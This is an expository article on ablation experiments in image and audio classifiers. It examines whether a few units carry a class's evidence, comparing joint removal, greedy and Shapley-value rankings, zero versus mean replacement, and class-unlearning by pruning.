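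Different classes seem to depend partly on the same blocks of layers, which are much coarser than units. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) switched whole blocks on and off in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, in every possible combination, to find out which blocks affect the output jointly. Some of the strongest joint effects recurred across images, and others varied with the class. But each block contains many units, so two classes could depend on different units in the same block.

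A small overlap between the units used for different classes can still be far above chance. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared the sets of neurons that help to detect text from different AI systems. Their average Jaccard similarity was 0.073, about 24 times the roughly 0.003 expected for random sets of the same sizes drawn from the model's 9,216 neurons.

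However, the whole network isn't always the right pool for estimating chance overlap. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, identified about 70 "class-specific" neurons for each of ten music genres in an audio transformer with 36,864 neurons. Classical music and jazz shared 26 of them, more than other pairs of genres. The 70 were chosen from the roughly 1% of neurons that respond most selectively, or about 350. Two random sets of 70 from that pool would share about 14 neurons, so the overlap between classical and jazz is roughly twice the chance level. Random sets from the whole network would share only about 0.13, and by that baseline the same overlap would be about 200 times chance.

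Kawamura and colleagues chose these neurons by when they fire, so they tested separately whether the neurons affect the output. Zeroing the 26 neurons that classical and jazz share improved accuracy on country and pop, and zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect. The result on a dataset of emotional speech was closer to what one would expect of shared units. Zeroing the 22 neurons that anger and happiness share lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed it little on the others.

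## What happens when a class's important units, or all the others, are removed together?

A group of units may matter much more, or much less, than removing them one at a time suggests. In case C of the ten-unit layer, no single removal changes the score, but the classifier stops choosing the class once eight units are removed. Two groups of researchers therefore removed a class's important units together and then, in a separate run, all the other units in the layer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this in AlexNet's conv5 layer, and Bau and colleagues in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

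### Nine units against 247 in AlexNet

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues again measured the average fall in the class score, but set many feature maps to zero at once. With the whole layer intact, the average score was 69.2.

| Units removed | Number of units | Fall in score | Score left | Fall per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 69.2 | |
| The discriminative units | about 9 | 48.6 | 20.6 | 5.4 |
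| All the others | about 247 | 28.8 | 40.4 | 0.12 |

Removing about 3.5% of the layer does more damage than removing the other 96.5%, and about 46 times as much per unit. Removing a few units with no real effect wouldn't take away 70% of the score, so the count of 9 is not mostly noise.

The paper calls this number only the "output score". It is probably the class's average probability in percent, because the paper describes such networks as ending in a vector of class probabilities, and 69.2 is plausible on that scale. The average doesn't show how many images the network still classified correctly. An average of 20.6 could mean that the class had a probability of about 20% on every image, or nearly 100% on a fifth of the images and nearly 0% on the rest. So the experiment can't establish whether the nine units are necessary or sufficient for the class to get the highest score.

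The two falls add up to 77.4, more than the original score of 69.2. If the units' contributions were additive, and the score were zero with the whole layer removed, the falls would sum to exactly 69.2. If the units were redundant, the sum would be smaller. In case C, for example, removing two units doesn't lower the score and removing the other eight lowers it by 6, so the falls sum to 6 instead of 10. In AlexNet the sum exceeds the original score, so each group of units seems to contribute more when the other group is present.

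The softmax alone could produce this effect. A probability p can't go below 0 or above 100%, but its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), have no such limits, so contributions can add up on that scale. The log-odds are 0.81 for the intact network (69.2%), −1.35 without the discriminative units (20.6%) and −0.39 without the others (40.4%). Removing the discriminative units lowers the log-odds by 2.16, and removing the others lowers them by 1.20. If these losses add up, removing the whole layer leaves log-odds of −2.55, or a probability of about 7%. The network has 21 outputs (20 classes and the background), so an even guess would give each about 5%. The conversion is rough because it treats an average over images as if it were a single image. Still, the published numbers look much like the result of contributions adding up before the softmax, and removing the nine discriminative units has a larger effect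 than removing the rest on this scale too.

Another problem is that the fall of 28.8 is a net figure. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues selected the discriminative units for raising the class score, but the other 247 include units that lower it, and removing those offsets part of the fall. Suppose nine units in a layer add 5 points each to the score, a hundred add 1 each, and the remaining 147 subtract half a point each. Removing the nine lowers the score by 45 points and removing all the others lowers it by only 26.5, even though the nine supply less than a third of the positive evidence.

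The researchers also chose the units and measured the joint damage on the same photographs, which the network had seen in training. Picking the units with the largest effects on a set of images and then measuring their effects on that same set exaggerates the damage somewhat. This is unlikely to explain much of a fall of 48.6, since each effect was already an average over all images of the class. But the experiment doesn't show how well the result carries over to new photographs.

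### Twenty units against 492 in VGG-16

Bau and colleagues ranked the units for each class using training images, then removed groups of units from the top or bottom of the ranking without retraining the network. They measured the effect on separate validation images, 100 for each of the 365 scene classes.

| Units left in the layer | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
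|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The ski resort class is typical. Removing each class's 20 most important units leaves an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points. Removing some of the least important units can even improve accuracy on the class.

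The contrast is sharper in VGG-16 than in AlexNet, although the important units make up a similar share of the layer (3.9% against 3.5%). In AlexNet, keeping only the nine important units preserves 58% of the class score. In VGG-16, balanced accuracy on ski resorts starts 31.4 points above chance, and keeping only the top 20 units preserves 27.7 of those points, or 88%. But class score and balanced accuracy measure different things, and balanced accuracy is especially easy for a small set of units to preserve.

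### What balanced accuracy hides

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ski-resort images that the network labels as ski resorts and the share of all other images that it labels as something else. A network that always or never answers "ski resort" scores 50%.

Bau and colleagues report only the average of R and T, but we can estimate each separately for most of their results. This estimate assumes that an image counts as a ski resort when that class has the highest score. The intact network mislabels 46.7% of the 36,500 validation images, so it wrongly assigns an average of about 47 images to each class. Because each class has 36,400 images from other classes, T is about 99.9% for a typical class, and a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that R is about 63%. Removing the top 4 units lowers R to about 28%, and removing the top 20 lowers it to about 7%. Balanced accuracy is therefore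 "near chance" because the network almost never recognises a ski resort, not because it is guessing.

The result for the top 20 units alone is harder to interpret. A balanced accuracy of 77.7% means that R and T sum to 155.4%, but several quite different networks would fit. One could recognise 55 of the 100 ski resorts and make almost no false alarms. Another could still recognise 63, like the intact network, but also label about 2,700 other scenes as ski resorts, so that only about one in 44 of the scenes it labelled as ski resorts would be correct. However, a network that labelled everything a ski resort would score only 50%, so the 20 units must carry a good deal of information about the class.

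Accuracy over all 365 classes can also hide damage to individual classes. Removing the top 20 units for ski resorts lowers it by only 0.7 points, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any effect. The large drop in accuracy on ski resorts accounts for about 0.15 points of this. The remaining 0.55 points could come from equally large drops in three or four other classes, with no loss in the rest.

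The classes most likely to be harmed are those that share features with ski resorts. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a similar pattern for groups of face-selective units. The more strongly images activated these units, the more recognition suffered when the researchers silenced them (a correlation of about −0.6). The relationship was nearly as strong when they silenced only the most selective 1% of units in each layer. More generally, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that properties of a unit that poorly predict its effect on overall accuracy can predict its importance for individual classes well.

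### Removing 492 units also disables the rival classes

In the ten-unit layer, the highest-scoring other class kept a score of 5.5 whichever units were removed. In a real network, the other classes' scores depend on the same layer, so removing nearly all of it lowers them too. The class being tested may then have the highest score with very little evidence.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph's true class a score of 10 and the best rival class a score of 8. A small group of important units adds 5 points to the true class's score and 2 to the rival's. All the other units in the layer add 5 to the true class's score and 6 to the rival's.

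| | Score of the class | Score of the rival | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 10 | 8 | 88% |
| Small group removed | 5 | 6 | 27% |
| All others removed | 5 | 2 | 95% |

The small group of important units and the rest of the layer contribute equally to the class's score, but the small group supplies most of the difference between that score and the rival class's. The class's score therefore falls below its rival's when the small group is removed, and stays above it when the other units are removed. These results make the small group look both necessary and sufficient, and the rest of the layer look useless.

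One could reasonably define evidence by this difference, since a classifier needs it to choose between classes. A unit that helps the rival more than the class would then be no evidence for the class. But the answer would depend on which rival is present. For example, the units that separate a ski resort from a bedroom may do nothing to separate it from a snowy mountain.

If the AlexNet score is a probability, the comparison between 48.6 and 28.8 has the same bias. Removing nine units that help one class leaves most of the other classes' important units in place. Removing the other 247 takes away almost all the units those classes rely on, which keeps the first class's probability higher than it would otherwise be. Those 247 units may therefore contribute a larger share of the class's own score than 28.8 suggests.

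Balanced accuracy only partly corrects for this, by counting false alarms. A photograph of a bedroom contains little that a snow or mountain unit would respond to, so the reduced network will probably not label it a ski resort, but it could easily mislabel a photograph of a snowy mountain. Suppose ten of the other 364 classes look so much like ski resorts that the reduced network labels all their images as ski resorts. T then falls by 2.7 points and balanced accuracy by 1.4. Ski resorts that the intact network had confused with one of those ten classes may also now get the right label, which raises R.

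So the 77.7% is good evidence that 20 units are enough to distinguish a ski resort from an average scene, but it is still unclear whether they are enough to distinguish it from similar scenes. A stricter test would compare the ski-resort score from the reduced network with the competing classes' scores from the intact network. That would probably be too strict, because removing 492 units may lower all the scores, but the existing test is clearly too lenient. Researchers could also measure accuracy on only ski resorts and a few similar classes.

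Removing the top 20 units is less vulnerable to this problem. The top-20 sets of two classes share less than one unit on average, so most other classes keep nearly all their important units. But a class's accuracy can still collapse after a modest fall in its score. With 364 other classes, the highest-scoring of them may be only slightly below it, and in the example above a loss of 3 points out of 10 is enough to put the class behind. An accuracy near chance shows that the network can't choose the class without those 20 units, but the other 492 may still supply much of its score.

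### The missing comparison with random units

Neither study's main results include a test that removes the same number of units chosen at random, so it's hard to know how much of the damage comes from which units were removed and how much from the number removed.

Removing a random set of units would almost certainly do far less damage than removing the important ones. At the average rate for the other 247 AlexNet units, removing nine of them would cause a drop of about 1 point, compared with 48.6 for the nine important units. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* describes an experiment that silenced random units after every convolutional layer of a face-recognition network. Silencing 10% did little harm, silencing 30% to 50% significantly worsened the later layers, and at 70% to 90% the network could no longer tell faces apart. The damage accumulated from layer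 to layer, so silencing a random 4% of a single layer should matter even less than silencing 10% of every layer did.

The all-class accuracies in VGG-16 partly substitute for the missing control, because the 20 units chosen for ski resorts are close to a random set for most scenes. Removing them lowers the average accuracy across all classes by about half a percentage point, and keeping only them leaves it at about 2%. The effects of the 20 units are therefore specific to ski resorts and perhaps a few similar scenes. The substitute is less convincing for the test that keeps only these units, because units chosen to support ski resorts may push images of other scenes into that class, whereas 20 random units wouldn't favour any class.

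Other studies have used random units as a control, but not to answer quite this question. Kawamura and colleagues found that class-specific neurons in their audio model affected classification more than random neurons did. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* includes ten control runs with random units, but it measures accuracy over all classes together.

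There is good support for the claim that removing a few important units does more damage than removing all the others. In VGG-16, this holds on new images and on average over 365 classes. In AlexNet, it holds for both probabilities and log-odds. Support is much weaker for the claim that the few units contain most of the evidence for the class. Units that lower the class's score can hide a large positive contribution from the rest of the layer. Removing all the other units also removes evidence for rival classes, which makes the few units look more sufficient than they are.

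The size of the effect may also depend on how researchers choose the set of units. Both studies ranked units by the damage caused by removing each one alone. A greedy search or a ranking by Shapley values might find a smaller set whose removal causes as much damage.

### The same test in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues ran both kinds of removal on all 1,000 ImageNet classes in ResNet-50. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, to find groups of units whose contributions to the top score tend to rise and fall together. For each class, they took the group whose activity best matched the presence of that class and ranked the units by their weight in the group. Then they removed a growing share of the top-ranked units, or kept only those units, and compared the network's accuracy on the class with that of the intact network.

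They also measured the effect on a randomly chosen class that the units had not been selected for. This shows whether the damage is specific to the target class, although it doesn't replace a comparison with removing a random set of units. Removing a few of the selected units hurt the target class much more than the other class. Keeping only the selected units produced networks that could accurately classify the target class and no other. The method also worked for broader categories made up of several ImageNet classes.

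The results for networks with only the selected units left may overstate how sufficient those units are, even more than balanced accuracy does. Each class's accuracy is given as a ratio to its accuracy in the intact network, and it seems to count only images of that class. If so, a network that labelled every image a black widow would score perfectly on black widows and zero on every other class. A network whose selected units really do recognise black widows would show the same pattern. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many images of other classes were labelled black widows.

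The contrast between the target and the other class depends on depth. In ResNet-50, it increased sharply from the sixth block to the seventh, so a class's important units become much easier to remove separately around the middle of the network. Removal was less effective in a vision transformer, though Melander and colleagues suggest they may not have found the best way to apply their method there.

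### Making a classifier forget one class

Privacy laws such as the European GDPR can require a company to delete someone's data, and retraining a model without those data is expensive. Researchers in machine unlearning remove a class's units as a quicker alternative, which would work if the model recognized the class using a small set of units that other classes didn't need.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, adapted TF-IDF, a measure from text search, to find the units most distinctive of a class. In text search, TF-IDF gives a word a high value for a document if the word is frequent there and rare elsewhere. The method deletes the units it finds, then retrains the network to restore its accuracy on the other classes. In a later comparison using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method left accuracy at 0% on the deleted class and 92.1%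 on the others. But retraining on only the other classes can itself reduce accuracy on the deleted class to 0%, so this result can't be attributed to deleting the units alone.

The best evidence without retraining comes from Gong, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*. They ranked the filters in each convolutional layer by how much more strongly they respond to the target class than to all the others, and weakened the top few percent. They did this in two versions of ResNet-18, one trained normally and one trained with an extra penalty for similarity between filters in the same layer, which pushes the filters to be orthogonal, or uncorrelated. The table gives accuracy on the target, which is one CIFAR-10 class, and on the other nine classes.

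| Filters weakened per layer | Target class, orthogonal training | Other classes, orthogonal training | Target class, ordinary training | Other classes, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.7% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| 2% | 42.0% | 92.8% | 84.4% | 92.3% |
| 3% | 16.1% | 91.9% | 76.4% | 92.2% |
| 4% | 1.7% | 90.4% | 68.3% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 43.3% | 89.6% |

Weakening 5% of the filters abolishes recognition of the class after orthogonal training, but leaves its accuracy at 43.3% after ordinary training. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with orthogonal training for all ten CIFAR-10 classes in three networks. The target class's accuracy fell to at most 1.0% in ResNet-18 and 4.3% in VGG-16, and always to 0.0% in ResNet-50. I calculate from their figures that the other nine classes lost an average of 4.5 percentage points in ResNet-18, 5.0 in ResNet-50 and 7.7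 in VGG-16.

To make the network forget a class, Gong and colleagues shrank the weights of the selected filters rather than deleting the filters. They shrank the highest-ranked filter's weights almost to zero and those of lower-ranked filters by less, down to a minimum of 40%. When they removed all the selected filters completely, accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 66.5%. In VGG-16, by contrast, removing the top 20 units for ski resorts barely affected the other scenes. One likely reason is that Gong and colleagues pruned every layer, including early layers whose edge and texture filters serve all classes. With only ten classes, each filter may also matter to a larger share of them.

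The 43.3% is also not enough to conclude that the evidence is spread out after ordinary training. Gong and colleagues ranked filters by their responses rather than their effect on the score, so the class may depend on a few filters that their ranking missed. The comparison does show that a small change in training can lead to very different results for the same architecture, task and pruning rule.

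*Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024) argues that disturbing one class's important units spares the other classes because the classes share few of these units. In a VGG-16 layer with 4,096 units, the researchers took the 400 most relevant units for each of ten classes and found only one unit that served as many as nine of them. They took this to suggest that each class has its own path through the network. But ten random sets of 400 would produce only about 0.00003 such units on average, so even one is strong evidence that classes share units. Disturbing that unit to remove one class could affect eight others.

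A network can also score 0% on a class and still contain information about it. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, and accuracy falls to 0% only when some other class outscores the target on every image of the target class. Subtracting a large constant from the target's score would have the same effect and leave everything the network had learned about the class intact. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) found that several existing unlearning methods come close to doing this. They rely heavily on shifts in the final layer's biases, or they preserve the structure of the "forgotten" class in deep layers.

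*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested how easily a network can relearn such classes. Two unlearning methods, SalUn and DELETE, had reduced accuracy on the target classes to about 0%. Without access to the original training data, the researchers typically restored it to between 69% and 97%, depending on the method and dataset, although some classes recovered very little. SalUn and DELETE adjust weights instead of deleting whole units, so these recovery rates may not apply to a pruned network. A linear probe on the remaining units would directly measure how much information about the class survives pruning.

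## Does the answer depend on how the important units are found and removed?

Most of the ablation studies described so far ranked units by removing each one alone and measuring the damage. This ranking can miss units that substitute for one another. Setting a removed unit's activation to zero can also give quite a different result from setting it to its average.

### Removing one unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a conv5 unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points, and accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15.

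Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall fall is the average of the falls for all classes. An average of 0.2 points over 365 classes makes 73 points in total, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. (The accuracies are rounded, so the total could be anywhere from about 37 to 110.)

Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowers accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowers it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although it lowers overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

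If we look only at the worst-hit of 365 classes, we would find some large falls in accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the units, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the result back. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when a real unit was removed, so individual units matter more for particular classes than arbitrary mixtures do.

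### Greedy removal

Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search to find a set of units for each class. They removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class, then repeated the test on the remaining units, with the earlier ones still removed, to choose each further unit. Choosing ten of 256 units this way takes 2,515 tests per class, whereas testing every possible set of ten would take about 280 million billion.

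On average, removing five units lowers a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowers it by more than 40. Since the average class starts at about 50%, removing ten units (4% of the layer) eliminates around four fifths of its accuracy. Removing random units has a negligible effect. The joint removals in AlexNet and VGG-16 lacked this control. The search seems to have used the same images that were used to measure the drops in accuracy, which would exaggerate them somewhat.

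*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a similar contrast in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Zeroing eight filters associated with a class lowered accuracy from 100% to 61.7% on images that the intact network had classified correctly. Zeroing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 points. The deer class was an exception, with a difference of only 4.7 points between zeroing the chosen filters and zeroing random ones.

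A greedy search avoids one mistake of the one-at-a-time ranking. Suppose two units are useful only together, so removing either one or both lowers accuracy by 5 points. Removing a third unit lowers it by 4. The one-at-a-time ranking puts the first two units at the top, and removing them lowers accuracy by only 5 points. A greedy search removes one of them and then the third unit, because removing the other would have no further effect. This lowers accuracy by 9 points.

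### Interchangeable units

Neither method handles the opposite case well. Suppose a layer's four units together produce a class score of 10. Units A and B are interchangeable, so the readout adds 6 whether one or both are present. Unit C adds 3 and unit D adds 1.

| Unit | Fall in score when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Units A and B supply most of the score, but removing either one alone does not change the score. The one-at-a-time ranking and the greedy search both select C, then D, and then either A or B. Removing those three leaves a score of 6, while removing A, B and C leaves 1.

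The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For a layer, the calculation starts with no units and adds them one at a time in a random order. Each unit gets credit for the improvement when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If either of two units alone gives the same improvement of 1 as both together, the first to join gets all the credit. Each is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half, although removing either one alone has no effect.

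In symbols, the value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where n is the number of units, V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S, so dividing by it gives each size equal weight. For the interchangeable pair, a unit adds 1 to the empty set and 0 to the set containing its twin, and half of 1 + 0 is one half.

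The Shapley values of all the units add up to the difference in performance between the full layer and the layer with all its units removed. In case C of the ten-unit layer, where ablating any one unit has no effect, each unit has a Shapley value of 1.

You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, uses the same example, with whole models in place of units, to argue that Shapley values fail to detect redundancy. Each model in the pair gets a value of one half even though either could be discarded without loss. The objection is fair if the aim is to find units that a network can spare. A Shapley value shows that a unit can contribute something, but only removing the units separately and together shows whether they can replace each other. Redundancy also divides the credit among more units. Twenty interchangeable units that are worth 1 together get 0.05 each,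 so a highly redundant feature may not reach the top of a Shapley ranking either.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested pairs of units in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing some pairs together did more damage than the two single removals combined. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the images of the digit 6 after losing either unit, but not after losing both. Meyes and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, but units that simply add to the score can produce the same result. This happens in case A of the ten-unit layer, where the class survives the loss of either large unit but not of both.

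Backup components are easier to find by repeating the test after removing other components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for a language model, comparing each component's effect in the intact model with its effect in the damaged one. In image classifiers, *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) found that removing the channels selected for a CIFAR-10 class usually reduced accuracy on that class to nearly 0%. The bird class was the exception in both architectures tested, and the researchers attributed this to backup pathways.

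### Shapley values for 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Computing these values exactly would require testing 2¹⁷²¹⁵ sets of other filters for each filter, so they used three shortcuts.

First, they sampled random orders for removing filters from the full network and recorded the loss of accuracy at each step. Second, they stopped when accuracy fell below a threshold (20% in one part of the paper, 10% in another), because later removals could reduce it little further. Removing about a tenth of the filters at random was enough to reach that point. Third, they kept a confidence interval for each filter and stopped sampling those clearly inside or outside the top 100. Even so, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines.

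The network's rapid collapse also means that interchangeable filters get less credit than the two-unit example suggests. An ordinary filter gets credit only if it is removed in the first tenth of the order, while the network still works. An interchangeable filter must also be removed after its twin, so it gets credit in about 0.5% of orders instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, it gets about a twentieth of the credit of an ordinary filter with the same effect, instead of half, though this is still more than a single ablation would give it, which is none.

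Removing the ten filters with the highest values for overall accuracy lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. The high-value filters are mostly in the earlier layers and serve many classes, so we learn little from this result about how the network recognises any one class.

Ghorbani and Zou therefore ran a separate search for the filters important to individual classes, measuring the share of each class's images that the network recognised. They first excluded the 20% of filters that mattered most for overall accuracy (about 3,440). The table gives the remaining accuracy on carousels for their method and for neuron conductance, which uses gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to the output.

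| Filters removed | Chosen by Shapley value | Chosen by neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 64% |
| 20 | 8% | 40% |

With 25 test images per class, 20% and 64% are 5 and 16 carousel images. The difference is large, but it is for only one class.

Across the four classes presented (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value also did more damage than removing those ranked highest by single ablation. Better handling of redundancy may be only part of the reason. The rankings used 25 images per class, so removing one filter can change accuracy only in steps of 4 percentage points. Most filters, removed alone, would probably change no predictions and tie at zero. Shapley values average each filter's effect over thousands of networks with other filters removed, which breaks many of those ties even if no two filters are interchangeable.

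The results also don't establish that ten or twenty filters carry most of the evidence for carousels. The excluded filters may matter more for carousels than any that remained, and excluding them makes it unsurprising that overall accuracy was preserved. The search also covered every layer, although class-specific filters were more common in the deeper ones, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for Bau and colleagues' sets of 20 from a single layer.

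### Zero or the average?

Zhou and colleagues remove a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero. Ghorbani and Zou fix each removed filter's output at its average over validation images, so that the next layer receives a signal with its usual average, though they use the phrase "zero out" for this.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of units from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing the units either at zero or at their average activation. Fixing them at their average did significantly more damage, so they used zero in their other experiments.

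A likely reason is that many units are inactive on most images. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest. Its average is 1, a value it never has. Zeroing it changes nothing on nine images out of ten, but fixing it at 1 gives the later layers a weak signal of its feature on every image, and fixing a hundred such units gives them a hundred weak signals at once.

A unit that is nearly always active rarely has a value of zero, so setting it to zero is a more unusual change than setting it to its average. The two methods should therefore agree best when average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern in language models. In five models with averages near zero, the damage from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero,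 the correlation was 0.541.

With a linear readout, zeroing unit i instead of fixing it at its average āᵢ changes a class's score by wᵢāᵢ on every image, where wᵢ is the class's weight for that unit. Each class has its own weights, so zeroing hundreds of units can give some classes a large advantage on all images. Fixing the units at their averages leaves each class's average score unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer it when keeping only a few units.

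Setting a filter's weights to zero doesn't always set its output to zero. If batch normalisation follows the filter, it subtracts a stored average and adds a learned constant, so the output can still be non-zero. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the activations directly.

### Activations that training never produced

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may resemble evidence for something else or conflict with the remaining components. Later layers may then receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and there is no reason to expect them to respond sensibly.

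To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2-small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the average. By their reasoning, at least 89% of the damage from zeroing that component came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of a language model, so the percentages may be very different for convolutional filters.

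When researchers apply this method to a single class, the reference images they use to choose the constant need to include other classes. If they use only photographs of hens, the best value for a hen unit will be typical of hens, so the unit will keep supplying evidence for hens and removing it will appear harmless. Using the unit's average over hen photographs has the same problem.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce combinations of activations outside the model's normal range. This is harmless if the next layer ignores the difference, but it can be misleading if the unusual activations reach the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks have no ground truth for telling which interventions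 succeeded for the right reason.

This matters more for AlexNet's conv5, which has a nonlinear readout, than for the last layer of ResNet-50, where removing a unit has the same effect on the score regardless of the other units' activations.

Tests that keep only a few units are probably the most sensitive to the removal method, because nearly every unit in the layer has an artificial value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a small set of components in a transformer and replaced the rest. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zeros, 5% when they were averages, and 3% when they came from another input. The researchers explain that zeroing also removes the components that oppose the prediction. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues and Bau and colleagues both zeroed the units they removed, so their results for the remaining few may also be inflated.

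Comparisons between sets of units can hold across replacement methods even when the amount of damage changes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing the neurons selected for one kind of task damaged that task more than replacing neurons selected for other kinds. This was true for all three replacement methods, including zero and the average.

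For images, a replacement value can also come from an edited copy of the same photograph. Żukowska and colleagues used software to remove the object and fill in the background, then took the replacement activations from the edited image. These activations are more realistic than zeros, but they still contain any evidence that came from the background, which changes what the test measures. For example, if a network recognises hens partly by the grass around them, the test does not remove the evidence from the grass.

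### Classes that improve after ablation

Removing units sometimes makes a network better at recognising a class. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and found that accuracy improved for some ImageNet classes but fell for most. The gains were larger when they removed fewer filters, and in layers that mattered less overall, such as the last convolutional layer. With 50 test images per class, each image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points, so small gains in a few of the 1,000 classes could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also saw slight gains after removing single units, in classes with no obvious connection to what the unit detected.

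The digit network is a clearer example. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, or around 50 images. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training leads the network to misclassify a few images of one digit because this lets it classify many more images of the others correctly. They may well be right, but accuracy on 5s could also have risen only because the damaged network labels more images of every digit as 5s.

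Shapley values can identify harmful units in advance, because a unit that lowers performance on average has a negative value. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters with negative values from a network that classifies faces as male or female. Accuracy on the faces of black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on the balanced test set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. They had not used these test images to choose the filters. Accuracy on the original dataset fell slightly, so the filters had helped somewhat with the photographs the network was trained on.

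A small set of units can also look better than a large one because the large set includes units that favour rival classes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes tests that kept a growing number of the top-ranked neurons for a class and removed the rest. Accuracy on the class rose, peaked, and then fell as the added neurons brought in competing or spurious features.

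## How can the remaining units, or a random sample, still recognise the class?

VGG-16 almost never recognises a ski resort after losing the 20 units that matter most for that class, but ResNet-50 still classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly when every class loses its ten most heavily weighted units. For some tasks, a random fifth of the units in ResNet-50's last layer works nearly as well as the whole layer. The two ResNet-50 results are the strongest evidence for distributed coding, but both depend on how the readout was trained and tested.

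### Ten units against 2,038

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) studied the last layer of ResNet-50, where each class score is a weighted sum of 2,048 units. They ranked the units by the absolute value of their weights. ImageNet accuracy was 74.0% with all the units, 58.5% with only the top ten and 55.2% with only the rest.

The evidence is quite concentrated, since the top ten units make up half a percent of the layer and do slightly better than the other 99.5%. But the layer is also redundant. If each reduced readout recognises only images that the full one recognises, at least 39.7% of all images (58.5 + 55.2 − 74.0) can be recognised from each group alone.

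Wong and colleagues' "top ten" must mean ten units for each class rather than ten for the whole layer, although they don't specify which. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, reached only 44.8% on ImageNet with 50 units for all 1,000 classes, even though they trained a new readout for those units, so ten units for the whole layer could hardly reach 58.5%.

The test therefore removes connections but leaves the units in place. A unit outside the top ten for hens stops contributing to the hen score, but it still contributes to every class whose top ten includes it. The 1,000 top-ten lists have 10,000 places in total, so the average unit is on about five lists, and the network may still be using nearly the whole layer. The top-ten result is fairer than a test that keeps only one class's units, because the rival classes keep their best units too.

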